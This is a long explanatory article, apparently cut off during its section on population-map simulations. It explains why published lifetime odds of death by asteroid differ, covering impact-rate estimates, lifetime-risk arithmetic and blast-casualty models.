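# The lifetime risk of dying in an asteroid impact, and why published estimates differ

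## What does a "1 in N" lifetime chance of death by asteroid mean?

The lifetime risk of dying in an asteroid impact is the chance that an asteroid or comet striking Earth will kill a given person during an average lifespan. Writers usually express it as odds of 1 in N. Statisticians get such odds for car crashes and shark attacks by counting deaths. Impacts have caused no significant loss of life in recorded history, so scientists instead estimate how often objects of each size hit Earth and how many people each impact would kill. From these estimates they calculate the long-run average number of deaths per year, then convert it to one person's risk over a lifetime.

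Published estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000. *Relax Chicken Little. It's statistics, not the sky*, a 1991 column in Canada's The Globe and Mail, disputed the odds of 1 in 6,000 that the press was then repeating. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993) arrived at 1 in 20,000 in *The Impact Hazard*, a draft chapter for a 1994 scientific book. The astronomer Phil Plait gave 1 in 700,000 in a 2008 column now on Slate. Hulick (2017) gave 1 in 75 million in *Should Humans Worry About Killer Asteroids?*, an article in a children's science magazine. Briefly's *How will you die?* gives 1 in 156,000 in its summary of a 2025 Mail Online story.

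| Odds of death | Date | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,000 | 1991 | Press (The Globe and Mail) |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1994 | Scientific book chapter (Morrison and colleagues) |
| 1 in 700,000 | 2008 | Astronomer's column (Slate) |
| 1 in 75 million | 2017 | Children's magazine (Hulick) |
| 1 in 156,000 | 2025 | Press (Briefly) |

### Near-Earth objects and impact energy

Near-Earth objects (NEOs) are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. The harm they can do depends mainly on their kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. Researchers measure this energy in megatons (MT). One megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT, about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules. At 20 kilometers per second, a typical speed for an asteroid reaching Earth, each ton of rock carries as much energy as nearly 50 tons of TNT. Mass grows with the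 cube of the diameter, so an object twice as wide delivers about eight times the energy.

*Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a National Research Council report to the US government on asteroid searches and defenses, puts the energy of a 25-meter object at about 1 megaton of TNT and that of a 50-meter object at about 10 megatons. Stony objects this small usually explode in the atmosphere before they reach the ground. These explosions, called airbursts, can still do damage below. In 2013, a 20-meter object exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured more than 1,500 people, according to the magazine *Astronomy*. A larger explosion in 1908 flattened at least 2,000 square kilometers of forest near the Tunguska River in Siberia.

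A 140-meter asteroid releases around 300 megatons of energy, enough to devastate a region. A 1-kilometer asteroid releases about 100,000 megatons, and its effects on climate and harvests might kill people all over the world. A 10-kilometer asteroid releases about 100 million megatons. One of roughly that size made the Chicxulub crater in Mexico 66 million years ago and ended the age of the dinosaurs.

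Large objects hit Earth much less often than small ones. The impact rate is the average number of impacts per year by objects above a given size, and its inverse is the average interval between impacts. In the National Research Council's table, the interval runs from about 200 years for a 25-meter object to about 100 million years for a 10-kilometer one. Dividing 1 by the interval in years gives the yearly chance of an impact. Physics Today's *The threat from cosmic flotsam* does this for an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, converting a mean interval of 100 million years into a chance of about 1 in 100 million in any given year.

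### From impacts to a person's odds

The calculation begins with the expected deaths per year for the whole world, A. Researchers divide impacts into size classes, multiply the yearly rate for each class by the average number of deaths per impact, and add up the results:

A = r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + r₃d₃ + …

Here r is the number of impacts per year in one size class, and d is the number of deaths an average impact in that class would cause. We get r by subtracting the rate of impacts above the class's upper size limit from the rate above its lower limit, so that no impact is counted twice.

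The astronomer Alan Harris published a short version of the sum in 2006, and the software writer Charles Petzold reproduced it (Petzold (2019), in *Murder by Rifle vs. Death by Meteor*). It has four rows, excluding the smallest objects, which kill nobody.

| Average interval | Average deaths per impact | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 25,000 | 25 |
| 10,000 years | 2 million | 200 |
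| 2 million years | 1 to 2 billion | 1,000 |
| 100 million years | everyone | 65 |

The last column adds up to 1,290 deaths a year. (Petzold's copy has "million" in the third row, but an average of 1,000 deaths a year at that interval requires billions of deaths per impact.) The deaths per impact are also averages over very unequal cases. Harris noted that only about one in five of the thousand-year impacts kills anyone, since most happen over ocean or empty land. An average of 25,000 deaths across all these impacts therefore implies an average of about 125,000 in those that kill anyone.

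The total is an average in the same sense. The actual number of deaths is zero in most years and enormous in a very few, a kind of risk the National Research Council calls "actuarial".

A person's annual risk is A/P, where P is the world population. This assumes that everyone faces the same risk.

The last step converts a year into a lifetime of T years. If the chance of dying from impacts in one year is A/P, the chance of surviving them that year is 1 − A/P. The chance of surviving them for T years in a row is that number multiplied by itself T times, and whatever remains is the lifetime risk:

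lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − A/P)ᵀ

When the annual risk (A/P) is this small, multiplying it by the number of years (T) gives almost exactly the lifetime risk.

Suppose that impacts cause 100 expected deaths a year. This number is invented, but it is close to the National Research Council's 2010 estimate of 91 a year for the residual risk, which excludes objects known to miss Earth in the coming century. With 8 billion people, the annual risk is 100 divided by 8 billion, or 1 in 80 million. Over 75 years it is 75 in 80 million, or about 1 in 1.07 million. Multiplying by 75 overstates the exact risk by less than one part in two million.

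Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years in a lifetime is inaccurate only for large risks. If a danger killed 1 person in 100 every year, multiplication would give a 75% chance of dying from it over 75 years. The exact formula gives 53%, because each year's 1% applies only to people who are still alive.

Dividing Harris's total of 1,290 deaths a year by the 2000 world population of 6.07 billion gives an annual risk of about 1 in 4.7 million. Over an 80-year life, the risk is 1 in 59,000, which Harris rounded to 1 in 60,000. This is a background risk, which counts all objects whether or not surveys have found them.

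The same conversion applies to car crashes, a more familiar risk. Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, gives an American's chance of dying in one as 1 in 9,395 a year and 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Dividing 9,395 by 120 gives the lifespan used in the conversion, about 78 years.

Comparing an annual risk with a lifetime risk can be badly misleading. Petzold wrote the article after seeing a claim that an American is more likely to be killed by a meteor than murdered with a rifle. The claim compared the annual risk of rifle murder, roughly 1 in a million, with the lifetime risk of death by asteroid, 1 in 700,000. Over 80 years, the rifle risk becomes 1 in 12,500, more than 50 times the asteroid risk.

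Authors also choose different values of T. Plait used 70 years and Petzold used 80. The 1991 figure of 1 in 6,000 covers only 50 years, as The Globe and Mail explained, so it is not a lifetime risk. The same reasoning over 75 years would give 1 in 4,000. These choices can change the odds by a factor of up to about two, which accounts for very little of the spread in published figures.

### Scaling geological time down to a lifetime

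Some asteroid impacts are so rare that the average time between them is many times the age of the human species, but they still contribute to a person's lifetime risk. This risk is easiest to calculate using the fraction of the population killed instead of the number of deaths. Each size class adds its yearly impact rate times that fraction to a person's yearly risk.

An impact that happens once in 100 million years and kills everyone gives each person an annual risk of death of 1 in 100 million. Over 70 years, the risk is 70 in 100 million, or about 1 in 1.4 million. Plait does the same calculation on Slate and rounds the result to 1 in 1.5 million. An impact that happens a thousand times as often, once in 100,000 years, but kills one person in a thousand gives the same lifetime odds, because the annual risk is 1/100,000 times 1/1,000, which is also 1 in 100 million.

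Both impacts give a person the same lifetime chance of death, about 1 in 1.4 million. The smaller impact has about a 1 in 1,400 chance of happening in a person's lifetime, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them if it does. The larger impact has only a 1 in 1.4 million chance of happening in that lifetime, but nobody would survive it.

The Planetary Society's *Sizing Up the Threat from Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* applies the method to two more realistic cases, with a lifetime rounded up to 100 years. The first is an explosion like Tunguska, assumed to happen every 1,000 years and to destroy about 1,000 square kilometers. A given person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of being in that area, so the annual risk is 1 in 500 million and the risk over a century is 1 in 5 million. The second is an impact that happens once in a million years and kills a quarter of the world's population, mostly through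 damage to the climate. The annual risk is then 1 in 4 million, and the risk over a century is 1 in 40,000. In this comparison, the rarer event is 125 times as dangerous to an individual because it kills far more people.

Readers can easily confuse the chance that an asteroid hits Earth with the chance that it kills a particular person. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) estimated that objects of 140 meters or more hit Earth at a rate of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or about once in 11,000 years. Over the 71 years they used as an average lifetime, the chance of such an impact somewhere on Earth is about 1 in 155. They compared this with the chances of events that befall individuals, such as lightning strikes, and found the impact more likely. They did not calculate anyone's chance of dying, and they warned against averaging over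 outcomes that range from no deaths to mass extinction. The odds of 1 in 156,000 reported in the press combine their result with an assumption that an impact kills one person in a thousand.

### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes a constant impact rate. Impacts were far more frequent in the first 700 million years of the solar system, but a slow decline over billions of years makes no difference within one lifetime. A constant rate also means that the chance of an impact is the same every year, however long ago the last one was. Many people misunderstand this when the rate is given as an average interval. Morrison and colleagues report a survey of 200 University of Oregon students who had first read a briefing on the hazard. Asked to interpret a statement that scientists expect a civilization-threatening impact every 300,000 to 1,000,000 years, 38% agreed that "no such asteroid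 will appear for thousands of years". Morrison and colleagues add that some of their fellow scientists had made a similar mistake.

The formula also assumes that impacts are independent, so that one does not make another more likely. Morrison and colleagues treated impacts as random in time but acknowledged that the breakup of a comet could produce a temporary shower of objects. Such clustering would not change the long-run average, but people living during a shower would face a much higher risk than the formula gives, and everyone else a somewhat lower one.

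The assumption of a fixed population has little effect on individual risk, because expected deaths grow with the population. With 5 billion people, Morrison and colleagues calculated that an impact every 100 million years that killed everyone would cause 50 expected deaths a year. With 8 billion people, the same impact would cause 80, and the individual risk would still be 1 in 100 million a year. But dividing an old estimate of deaths by a newer population understates the risk. Dividing Harris's estimate of 1,290 deaths a year by today's 8.1 billion people would give a risk of 1 in 6.3 million a year instead of 1 in 4.7 million, and the risk would appear to have fallen only because the population grew.

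Finally, dividing by P spreads the risk equally over everyone alive. Harris's article puts the American toll at 60 deaths a year, which Petzold reconstructs as the US share of the world population applied to the 1,290 deaths. Equal risk is a reasonable first approximation for an impact that ruins harvests worldwide, but a poor one for smaller impacts, where the danger depends on how many people live nearby and, if the object falls in the ocean, on how close they live to the coast. The risk also depends on age, since odds over 75 years apply to a newborn. In the invented example above, a person with 25 years left would face a risk of 1 in 3.2 million.

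## How often do asteroids of each size hit Earth?

Large asteroid impacts are too rare to count as they happen, so scientists estimate impact rates from three kinds of evidence. Craters on the Moon record impacts over billions of years, telescope surveys show how many objects now pass near Earth, and satellites and sound sensors detect small objects as they explode in the atmosphere.

### Craters

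Geologists have confirmed more than 170 impact craters on Earth, but water and the movement of tectonic plates have destroyed many others, as the National Research Council notes. The Moon has no weather or plate tectonics, so its craters last far longer.

Researchers estimate the Moon's impact rate by counting the craters above a given size on a lunar plain and dividing by the plain's area and age. The ages come from radioactive elements in rocks that astronauts and probes brought back. Earth is larger than the Moon and has stronger gravity, so it receives about 20 times as many impacts. Researchers must also work out how large an object made each crater. *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024), a model of the population of near-Earth objects, assumes that a 1-kilometer asteroid makes a lunar crater about 20 kilometers wide and a 40-meter asteroid makes one about 1 kilometer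 wide.

Crater counts have weaknesses for both small and large impacts. Debris from a large impact falls back and makes secondary craters, many less than 1 kilometer wide, and counting these as separate impacts overestimates the rate of small ones. Large craters are too rare on the young plains to count reliably, so researchers count them on older ground, where the impacting objects may have differed from today's NEOs.

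Nesvorný and colleagues used telescope data on the objects now in orbit to predict how many craters the Moon should gain. Their prediction fell roughly between two standard crater counts, which is good agreement given the problems with both counts.

Recent lunar craters give a less precise rate. Repeated photographs from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter show 16 new craters at least 10 meters wide, which implies about 184 a year over the whole Moon. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (Cheng and Scolnic, 2026) converts this number into a rate for objects over 10 meters. These craters may be 17 to 44 times as wide as the objects that made them, and that uncertainty alone changes the rate by a factor of nine.

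### Telescope surveys

To calculate an impact rate from telescope observations, researchers estimate how many NEOs exist above a given size, then multiply that number by the average chance that an individual NEO hits Earth in a year.

The first step is to correct for objects that telescopes miss. In *NEOMOD 2*, Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2023) used about 14,000 NEOs that a telescope on Mount Lemmon, Arizona, detected between 2013 and 2022. They calculated the telescope's chance of detecting an object for each combination of orbit type and brightness. To be detected, an object had to be in a part of the sky that the telescope photographed, be bright enough, and move slowly enough that its image didn't smear into a faint streak. To determine how bright an object had to be, they checked which known asteroids the software detected and which it missed each night. If the chance of detection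 for one type of object is 1 in 4 and the telescope found 100 of them, about 400 exist.

Harris and Chodas (2021), in *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated*, used another method, based on the share of objects detected by a survey that are already in the catalog. If 90% of them are, the catalog contains roughly 90% of the population.

The two methods agree closely on large objects. Harris and Chodas estimated a total of 940 ± 10 objects bright enough to be about 1 kilometer across, and the NEOMOD 2 estimate is 936 ± 29. Deienno, Denneau and colleagues (2024), in *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes*, repeated the NEOMOD 2 analysis with four telescopes in Hawaii, Chile and South Africa that together cover the whole sky. They estimated that astronomers had found 88% of these objects, compared with 91% in NEOMOD 2.

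The methods give different estimates for small objects. Below about 55 meters, surveys too rarely detect the same object twice for the second method to work, so Harris and Chodas assumed a trend and adjusted it to fit fireball records. At around 10 meters, their estimated population is three times as large as the one in NEOMOD 2. Deienno and colleagues advise against taking the extrapolated part at face value.

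For the second step, Nesvorný and colleagues simulated 100,000 asteroids from each of 11 parts of the asteroid belt and recorded which ones hit a planet. A large NEO has about a 1.5 in a billion chance of hitting Earth in a given year, compared with about 2.9 in a billion for a 10-meter object. The chance is higher for small NEOs because they come more often from the inner part of the belt, and asteroids from there are more likely to hit Earth. Combining the two steps gives one impact by an object over 1 kilometer about every 650,000 years.

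### From brightness to size

Most survey telescopes measure an asteroid's brightness but not its size. Astronomers first correct for distance, which gives the absolute magnitude (H), the brightness the asteroid would have at a standard distance from Earth and the Sun. A smaller H means a brighter object. A small pale asteroid and a large dark one can have the same H, so the diameter D also depends on the albedo p, the fraction of sunlight that the surface reflects:

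D = 1,329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √p

Astronomers usually treat H = 22 as equivalent to a diameter of 140 meters, which assumes that the asteroid reflects 14% of the light that hits it (an albedo of 0.14). If it reflects only 5%, an asteroid with the same H is 237 meters across and has nearly five times the volume and, at the same density and speed, nearly five times the energy.

Infrared telescopes can reduce this error because they detect an asteroid's heat, which depends much less on how dark the asteroid is. For NEOMOD 3, Nesvorný and colleagues used infrared measurements of 428 NEOs from NASA's WISE spacecraft. The albedos fell into a dark group peaking near 0.03 and a bright group peaking near 0.17. Three ways of applying these albedos to the whole population gave estimates of 18,000, 20,000 and 22,100 objects over 140 meters. WISE detected so few objects smaller than 100 meters that the albedos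 at those sizes are an extrapolation.

The values of H can also be wrong. In 2020, the official catalog listed 898 known NEOs with H below 17.75, the usual cutoff for 1 kilometer. By March 2023, only 805 were below that cutoff, even though astronomers had kept finding new ones, because better measurements had shown that many were slightly fainter than previously thought. Harris and Chodas concluded that the number of NEOs above a given diameter is much less certain than the number above a given brightness.

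### Average intervals between impacts

The National Research Council's 2010 intervals between impacts are a useful baseline. The right-hand column gives newer estimates from NEOMOD 3. The estimates for asteroids from 140 meters to 1 kilometer are ranges because albedo can be applied in different ways.

| Diameter of at least | National Research Council (2010) | NEOMOD 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2,000 years | 3,000 to 5,000 years |
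| 140 m | 30,000 years | 19,000 to 24,000 years |
| 300 m | 100,000 years | 55,000 to 69,000 years |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | 570,000 to 660,000 years |
| 5 km | 30 million years | about 33 million years |
| 10 km | 100 million years | about 200 million years |

The newer 50-meter figure comes from interpolating between the model's rates at 30 and 100 meters. The 10-kilometer figure extends the model's trend for large objects and is very rough because so few NEOs are that big. A single impact of this size in the past 66 million years fits either interval.

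The estimates differ more for 140 meters than for 1 kilometer, where they nearly agree. For objects with H below 22, NEOMOD 2 gives an interval of 21,400 years between impacts, while Harris and Chodas's figures give 37,000 years. Most of the difference comes from the chance that each object hits Earth. Harris and Chodas used the chance for large NEOs, 1.5 in a billion a year, at every size. In NEOMOD 2, the chance at H = 22 is 2.4 in a billion a year. The higher value is better supported because it follows from simulations of where small NEOs come from.

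### The 11,000-year estimate

The shorter interval that Nugent and colleagues found, which underlies the press odds of 1 in 156,000, comes from a simulation. They used NEOMOD 2 to generate 5 million imaginary NEOs and sent their orbits to Horizons, a NASA service that calculates the paths of objects in the solar system. The service followed each object for 150 years, and three of them hit Earth. Five million objects over 150 years amount to 750 million object-years, so the chance of impact per object is

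3 / 750,000,000 = 4 × 10⁻⁹ a year

To estimate the total number of objects, Nugent and colleagues assumed that the 10,502 found by mid-2023 were 46% of them, the average of three published estimates. That gives about 22,800 objects, and multiplying by 4 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per object per year gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year.

They compared this with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 25,000 years, which they list for both NEOMOD 2 and Harris and Chodas. This rounded figure hides the difference between once in 21,400 years and once in 37,000 years. Their own rate is about twice as high, but three impacts are too few to show a real difference. To indicate the uncertainty, they calculated that two impacts would have given a rate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and four would have given 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

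The statistical uncertainty is much wider. Random events that happen three times on average will often happen once or six times. If the true average for a simulation of this size were 8.8 impacts, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62, three or more would be equally unusual. The 95% range is therefore 0.62 to 8.8 impacts, which corresponds to rates of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or average intervals of about 4,000 to 53,000 years.

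Both of the other estimates lie well inside this range. NEOMOD 2's own rate would produce an average of about 1.5 impacts in such a simulation, and three or more about one time in five. The simulated objects also came from NEOMOD 2, so chance is the most likely reason for the difference. Other calculations also give a lower chance of impact per object. *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) cites a 2021 value of 1.66 × 10⁻⁹ a year for objects larger than a few hundred meters. An interval of around 20,000 years is therefore a better estimate than 11,000.

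### The dip below 1 kilometer

Asteroids become more numerous as size decreases, but at an uneven rate. In NEOMOD 3, halving the diameter multiplies the number of objects by about six above 1.4 kilometers, by less than three between 278 and 44 meters, and by about six again below 44 meters. On a graph of number against size, the middle sizes fall below the straight line that joins the two ends. Astronomers call this shortfall the dip.

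The Spacewatch astronomical survey found signs of a dip by 2000, and Harris found it again in 2009 with more data. The numbers of small, fresh craters on the Moon and Mars are broadly consistent with it.

The dip lowers the estimated danger from medium-sized asteroids. A 2003 NASA study had assumed a straight line from large objects to small ones. According to the National Research Council, the dip might make impacts by objects of 50 to 500 meters two to three times rarer than that study estimated. Expected deaths from those impacts would fall by the same factor.

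### Tunguska-sized objects and fireballs

Estimates of how often Tunguska-like explosions occur range from every few hundred years to every few thousand, partly because scientists disagree about the size of the object. Scientists used earthquake and air-pressure records to estimate an energy of 10 to 20 megatons, and the National Research Council put the interval for such explosions at about 2,000 years. Simulations by Mark Boslough and David Crawford suggest that 3 to 5 megatons could have done the same damage, because a falling asteroid carries much of its energy downward. Objects of that energy arrive every few hundred years, according to the Council's figures.

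The number of such objects is also uncertain. In NEOMOD 3, an object over 30 meters hits Earth about once every 1,000 years, roughly a third of the rate that the Council's table implies. The 1908 explosion is not enough to show which rate is right. The chance of at least one impact since 1908 is about 11% if the average interval is 1,000 years, and about 33% if it is 300 years.

Fireball records suggest that small asteroids hit Earth more often than telescope observations imply. US government satellites detect the flash when an asteroid explodes in the atmosphere, and researchers calculate the asteroid's size from its energy and speed. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (Chow and Brown, 2025) reports 14 objects larger than about 7.5 meters in 30 years of these records, or nearly one every two years. Population estimates from telescopes imply one every 20 to 40 years.

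Measurement errors in the fireball data are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Chow and Brown report that the satellite energies differ from those measured by weather satellites by much less than a factor of two. Even a factor-of-two error in energy would change the diameter by only 26% and the rate by less than a factor of two.

Cheng and Scolnic compared four sets of fireball records with a simulation, using a common size threshold of 10 meters. The observed impact rates were 2 to 21 times the simulated rate, with a ratio of 6.6 for Chow and Brown's data. The simulation comes from a companion paper, *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. I* (2026), and produces about one impact every 30 years. Short-period comets account for about half of that rate, but their share is based on a single simulated comet that hit Earth, which the researchers scaled up to about five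 impacts. Comets might narrow the gap, but one simulated impact is very weak evidence of this.

Another explanation is that Earth's gravity pulls apart loosely bound asteroids that pass close by. The fragments would stay on orbits that bring them back toward Earth, so they would hit more often than other small NEOs. Nesvorný and colleagues found more small objects on such orbits than their model predicted. When they added these breakups to NEOMOD 2, the interval between impacts by objects about 10 meters across fell from 29 years to 17. Chow and Brown looked for the same pattern in the orbits of their 14 objects. They found no evidence of a breakup in the last 10,000 years and only weak evidence of older ones, although 14 objects are too few for a firm conclusion.

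Small NEOs may also be darker than the models assume, which would mean that they are larger than they appear and that more of them exceed 10 meters. Nesvorný and colleagues raise this possibility in NEOMOD 3, which estimates about 40 years between impacts at this size, four times the interval in the fireball estimate they cite.

The gap has little effect on expected deaths unless it extends to larger objects. *Debiased orbit and absolute-magnitude distributions for near-Earth objects* (2018) reports a potentially significant discrepancy for objects the size of those at Chelyabinsk and Tunguska, but very few such events are known. Extending the NEOMOD 3 rate to 20 meters gives an average of roughly 240 to 340 years between impacts, so a 30-year record would have about a 1 in 10 chance of including an event like Chelyabinsk. One such event is not enough to show that the model is wrong.

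### Comets

Long-period comets take more than 200 years to orbit the Sun, and most spend nearly all of that time too far away for telescopes to see. The National Research Council cites an estimate that these comets accounted for less than about 1% of the total impact risk before large-scale asteroid surveys began. Even if this estimate were several times too low, comets would barely change the background risk.

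Long-period comets make up a growing share of the remaining risk as surveys find asteroids and rule out impacts. No planned survey could catalog the dangerous ones in advance, and astronomers would probably discover one only months to a few years before it hit. The Council expected that comets might dominate the remaining unknown threat once surveys had found 90% of NEOs over 140 meters.

### Has the rate changed?

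Some geologists have argued from the ages of craters that the impact rate doubled or tripled within the last few hundred million years. Others suspect that erosion and burial have hidden large craters on Earth, and that estimates of the rate of large impacts based on known craters are therefore too low.

Neither claim has much effect on today's risk, because current estimates come mainly from objects now in orbit. The NEOMOD 2 estimate is 936 NEOs of about 1 kilometer or more, of which astronomers had found 854 by October 2022. For the true rate to be twice as high, with the same chance of impact per object, about 1,000 large NEOs would have to be undiscovered, but the model's estimate is 44 to 123. A past change in the rate would matter more for the largest impacts, because scientists check how often those occur partly by using ancient craters.

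Estimates for smaller objects have also been fairly stable. Nugent and colleagues list a 1958 estimate by the astronomer Ernst Öpik of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year for objects over 130 meters, or about one every 22,000 years. NEOMOD 2 gives almost the same interval for 140 meters. Nugent and colleagues conclude that surveys are unlikely to have missed a large group of asteroids on unfamiliar orbits. Interstellar objects are a possible exception, but they are probably rare.

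The rate of very small impacts could vary over shorter periods if a few breakups near Earth produced many of the small fragments. Nesvorný and colleagues assumed a steady supply of fragments but acknowledged that this would be wrong if a few chance events dominated.

### How much can the rate explain?

These uncertainties in impact rates affect the expected number of deaths, which Harris calculated as 1,290 a year. Estimates of the rate of Tunguska-sized impacts vary by a factor of about ten. Harris's thousand-year impacts account for only 25 of the expected deaths, so a tenfold increase in their rate would add 225, or 17% of the total. The main estimates for objects of 140 to 300 meters differ by about a factor of two. Doubling the rate of Harris's ten-thousand-year impacts, which involve objects of roughly this size or a little smaller, would add 200 deaths a year.

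Impacts by objects over 1 kilometer cause most of the expected deaths, and scientists know their rate best. Recent estimates of the average time between these impacts range from 570,000 to 750,000 years, a difference of about 30%. Harris estimates that one class of impacts happens once every two million years, and raising that rate by 30% would add 300 expected deaths a year. The rate for 10-kilometer objects is uncertain by at least a factor of two, but doubling it would add only 65 expected deaths a year.

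If all of these rates were too low, the total would rise by about 60%, and the lifetime odds would go from 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 37,000. Errors in impact rates can therefore explain only a very small part of the spread in published odds. They matter more for the residual risk, where small objects make up a larger share of the expected deaths.

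## How many people would a local or regional impact kill?

Asteroids about 50 to 300 meters across kill people through blast and heat and, if they fall in the ocean, through tsunamis. They are probably too small to ruin harvests worldwide. The death toll depends on the asteroid's energy, the height at which it explodes and the number of people nearby.

### From entry to airburst or crater

As an asteroid enters the atmosphere, the pressure of the air on its front is roughly the air's density times the square of the asteroid's speed. The asteroid breaks up when this pressure exceeds its strength. Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson, in *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model* (2017), assumed strengths of 0.1 to 10 megapascals, or about 1 to 100 times the air pressure at sea level. At a typical speed of 20 kilometers per second, a rock with a strength of 1 megapascal breaks up a little over 40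 kilometers above the ground, where the air's density is 2.5 grams per cubic meter.

An asteroid's size hardly affects the height at which it first breaks up, but it does affect what happens next. The fragments spread sideways, so they meet more air, slow down faster and break again. A small asteroid loses most of its energy this way while descending a few kilometers, which produces an airburst. A large one reaches the ground before its fragments have spread far and makes a crater.

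Estimates of the size at which stony asteroids reach the ground vary widely. Morrison and colleagues put it at 200 to 300 meters, while a 2003 study for NASA by Stokes and colleagues used 150 meters. In simulations by Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson (*Asteroid Impact Effects And Their Immediate Hazards For Human Populations*, 2017), some stony objects as small as 56 meters hit the ground, but only with a very specific combination of speed and angle. An object that enters at a shallow angle is more likely to explode in the air (*Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment*, 2017). Iron asteroids are much stronger, and one only about 40 meters wide made the 1.2-kilometer-wide Meteor Crater in Arizona.

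*On the influence of impact effect modelling for global asteroid impact risk* (Rumpf, Lewis and Atkinson, 2016) includes examples of an airburst and a ground impact. A 50-meter stone entering the atmosphere steeply at 22 kilometers per second starts to break up 57 kilometers above the ground and bursts at about 5 kilometers, releasing about 11 megatons. A 250-meter stone entering at 27 kilometers per second hits the ground at 88% of that speed and makes a crater nearly 5 kilometers wide. Ten kilometers from the impact, the air pressure briefly rises by about ten atmospheres, the wind reaches 800 meters per second, and 2 meters of debris cover the ground.

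### Blast and heat

The explosion sends out a shock wave, which is a sudden jump in air pressure followed by a violent wind. The pressure can rupture internal organs and collapse buildings, while the wind throws people and debris through the air. Mathias and colleagues counted everyone within the area where the pressure rises by at least 4 pounds per square inch, a little over a quarter of normal air pressure. They used a formula that Hills and Goda had derived in 1993 from nuclear test data:

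r = 2.09h − 0.449h²E^(−1/3) + 5.08E^(1/3)

Here r is the radius of the damaged area in kilometers, h is the height of the explosion in kilometers, and E is its energy in megatons. A 10-megaton explosion at ground level damages everything within 10.9 kilometers. At a height of 5 kilometers, the radius grows to 16.2 kilometers, which more than doubles the damaged area. At 10 kilometers, the radius shrinks to 11 kilometers, and above about 14 kilometers no place on the ground reaches the threshold.

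The explosion also gives off heat that can burn skin and start fires, but scientists are unsure what fraction of the energy takes this form. If it is 0.3%, the central value Mathias and colleagues used, a 10-megaton explosion at a height of 5 kilometers causes third-degree burns out to about 3 kilometers, far less than the reach of the blast. If it is 3%, the top of their range, the burns extend to about 17 kilometers, slightly farther than the blast damage.

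The 2013 explosion over Chelyabinsk shows how much the height of an explosion matters. The asteroid entered at an angle of only 18 degrees and exploded 30 to 40 kilometers above the ground. The shock wave knocked people down and broke windows, and flying glass cut many people. Some reported burns or temporary blindness from the flash. Mathias and colleagues put the damage at $33 million. Rumpf and colleagues think an object of the same size might have killed people if it had arrived faster or at a steeper angle.

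The Tunguska object of 1908 was larger, perhaps 30 to 50 meters, and exploded much lower, at about 10 kilometers. It burned trees over about 300 square kilometers and flattened them over at least 2,000 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of 25 kilometers. But for a 15-megaton explosion at that height, the formula gives a radius of only 15 kilometers. Trees may fall at pressures below the formula's threshold, or the formula may underestimate the damage because it models a falling asteroid as a stationary explosion.

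### The two-thirds rule

Morrison and colleagues used a simpler rule, which they calibrated with Tunguska. They assumed that buildings would collapse over about the same area as trees had fallen, and that everyone in that area would die. For an explosion of Y megatons, the area in hectares is

A = 10⁴ × Y^(2/3)

A hectare is a hundredth of a square kilometer. The power of 2/3 arises because the volume that an explosion fills with damaging pressure is proportional to its energy. The radius therefore grows with the cube root of the energy, and the area grows with the square of the radius. For example, an explosion with eight times the energy destroys four times the area.

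To get the number of deaths, Morrison and colleagues multiplied the area by an average population density of 0.2 people per hectare:

N = 2 × 10³ × Y^(2/3)

Morrison and colleagues calculated that an impact like Tunguska would kill about 14,000 people on average. This corresponds to an energy of 18.5 megatons, near the top of the usual range of 10 to 20 megatons, and a destroyed area of 700 square kilometers. At 10 megatons, their rule gives 9,300 deaths. The rule is somewhat cautious about area, since they put the flattened forest at 1,000 square kilometers and the National Research Council put it at 2,000.

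The assumed population density is too low for land alone. In 1993, about 5.5 billion people lived on the world's 14.9 billion hectares of land, an average of 0.37 people per hectare. With today's 8.2 billion people, the average is 0.55. At these densities, the same explosion over land would have killed an average of 26,000 people in 1993 and would kill an average of 38,000 today.

Morrison and colleagues probably chose 0.2 because they applied the rule to impacts in shallow coastal water as well as on land. They treated about half of Earth's surface as deep ocean, and spreading 5.5 billion people over the other half gives 0.22 people per hectare. The figure of 14,000 is therefore an average for impacts on land or near a coast. The average for impacts anywhere on Earth was half as large, and with today's population it would be about 11,000.

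The average is a poor estimate for any particular impact, because most places have far fewer people than average and a few have far more. In a metropolitan area with 50 people per hectare, the same 70,000 hectares would contain 3.5 million people.

The rule also fails for small objects because it ignores the height of the explosion. The Chelyabinsk asteroid released roughly half a megaton and killed no one, but the rule would predict about 1,300 deaths. Morrison and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the rule only above 10 megatons, because they assumed the atmosphere stops nearly everything smaller.

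### Simulating impacts on a real population map

Later researchers replaced the average density with maps of where people live. In the 2003 study for NASA, Stokes and colleagues divided the world into about 9.3 million cells and placed an impact of each size at the center of every cell. They counted everyone within Hills and Goda's radius of destruction as dead. That radius was 7.3 kilometers for a 50-meter asteroid and 45 kilometers for a 200-meter one. They gave impacts near the poles less weight because the cells there are smaller.

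About 75% of the impacts killed nobody, because they hit the ocean or uninhabited land. The table shows the share of impacts that exceeded each death toll.

| Deaths | 50-meter asteroid | 200-meter asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 24% | 29% |
| More than 1,000 | 11% | 27% |
| More than 10,000 | 6% | 21% |
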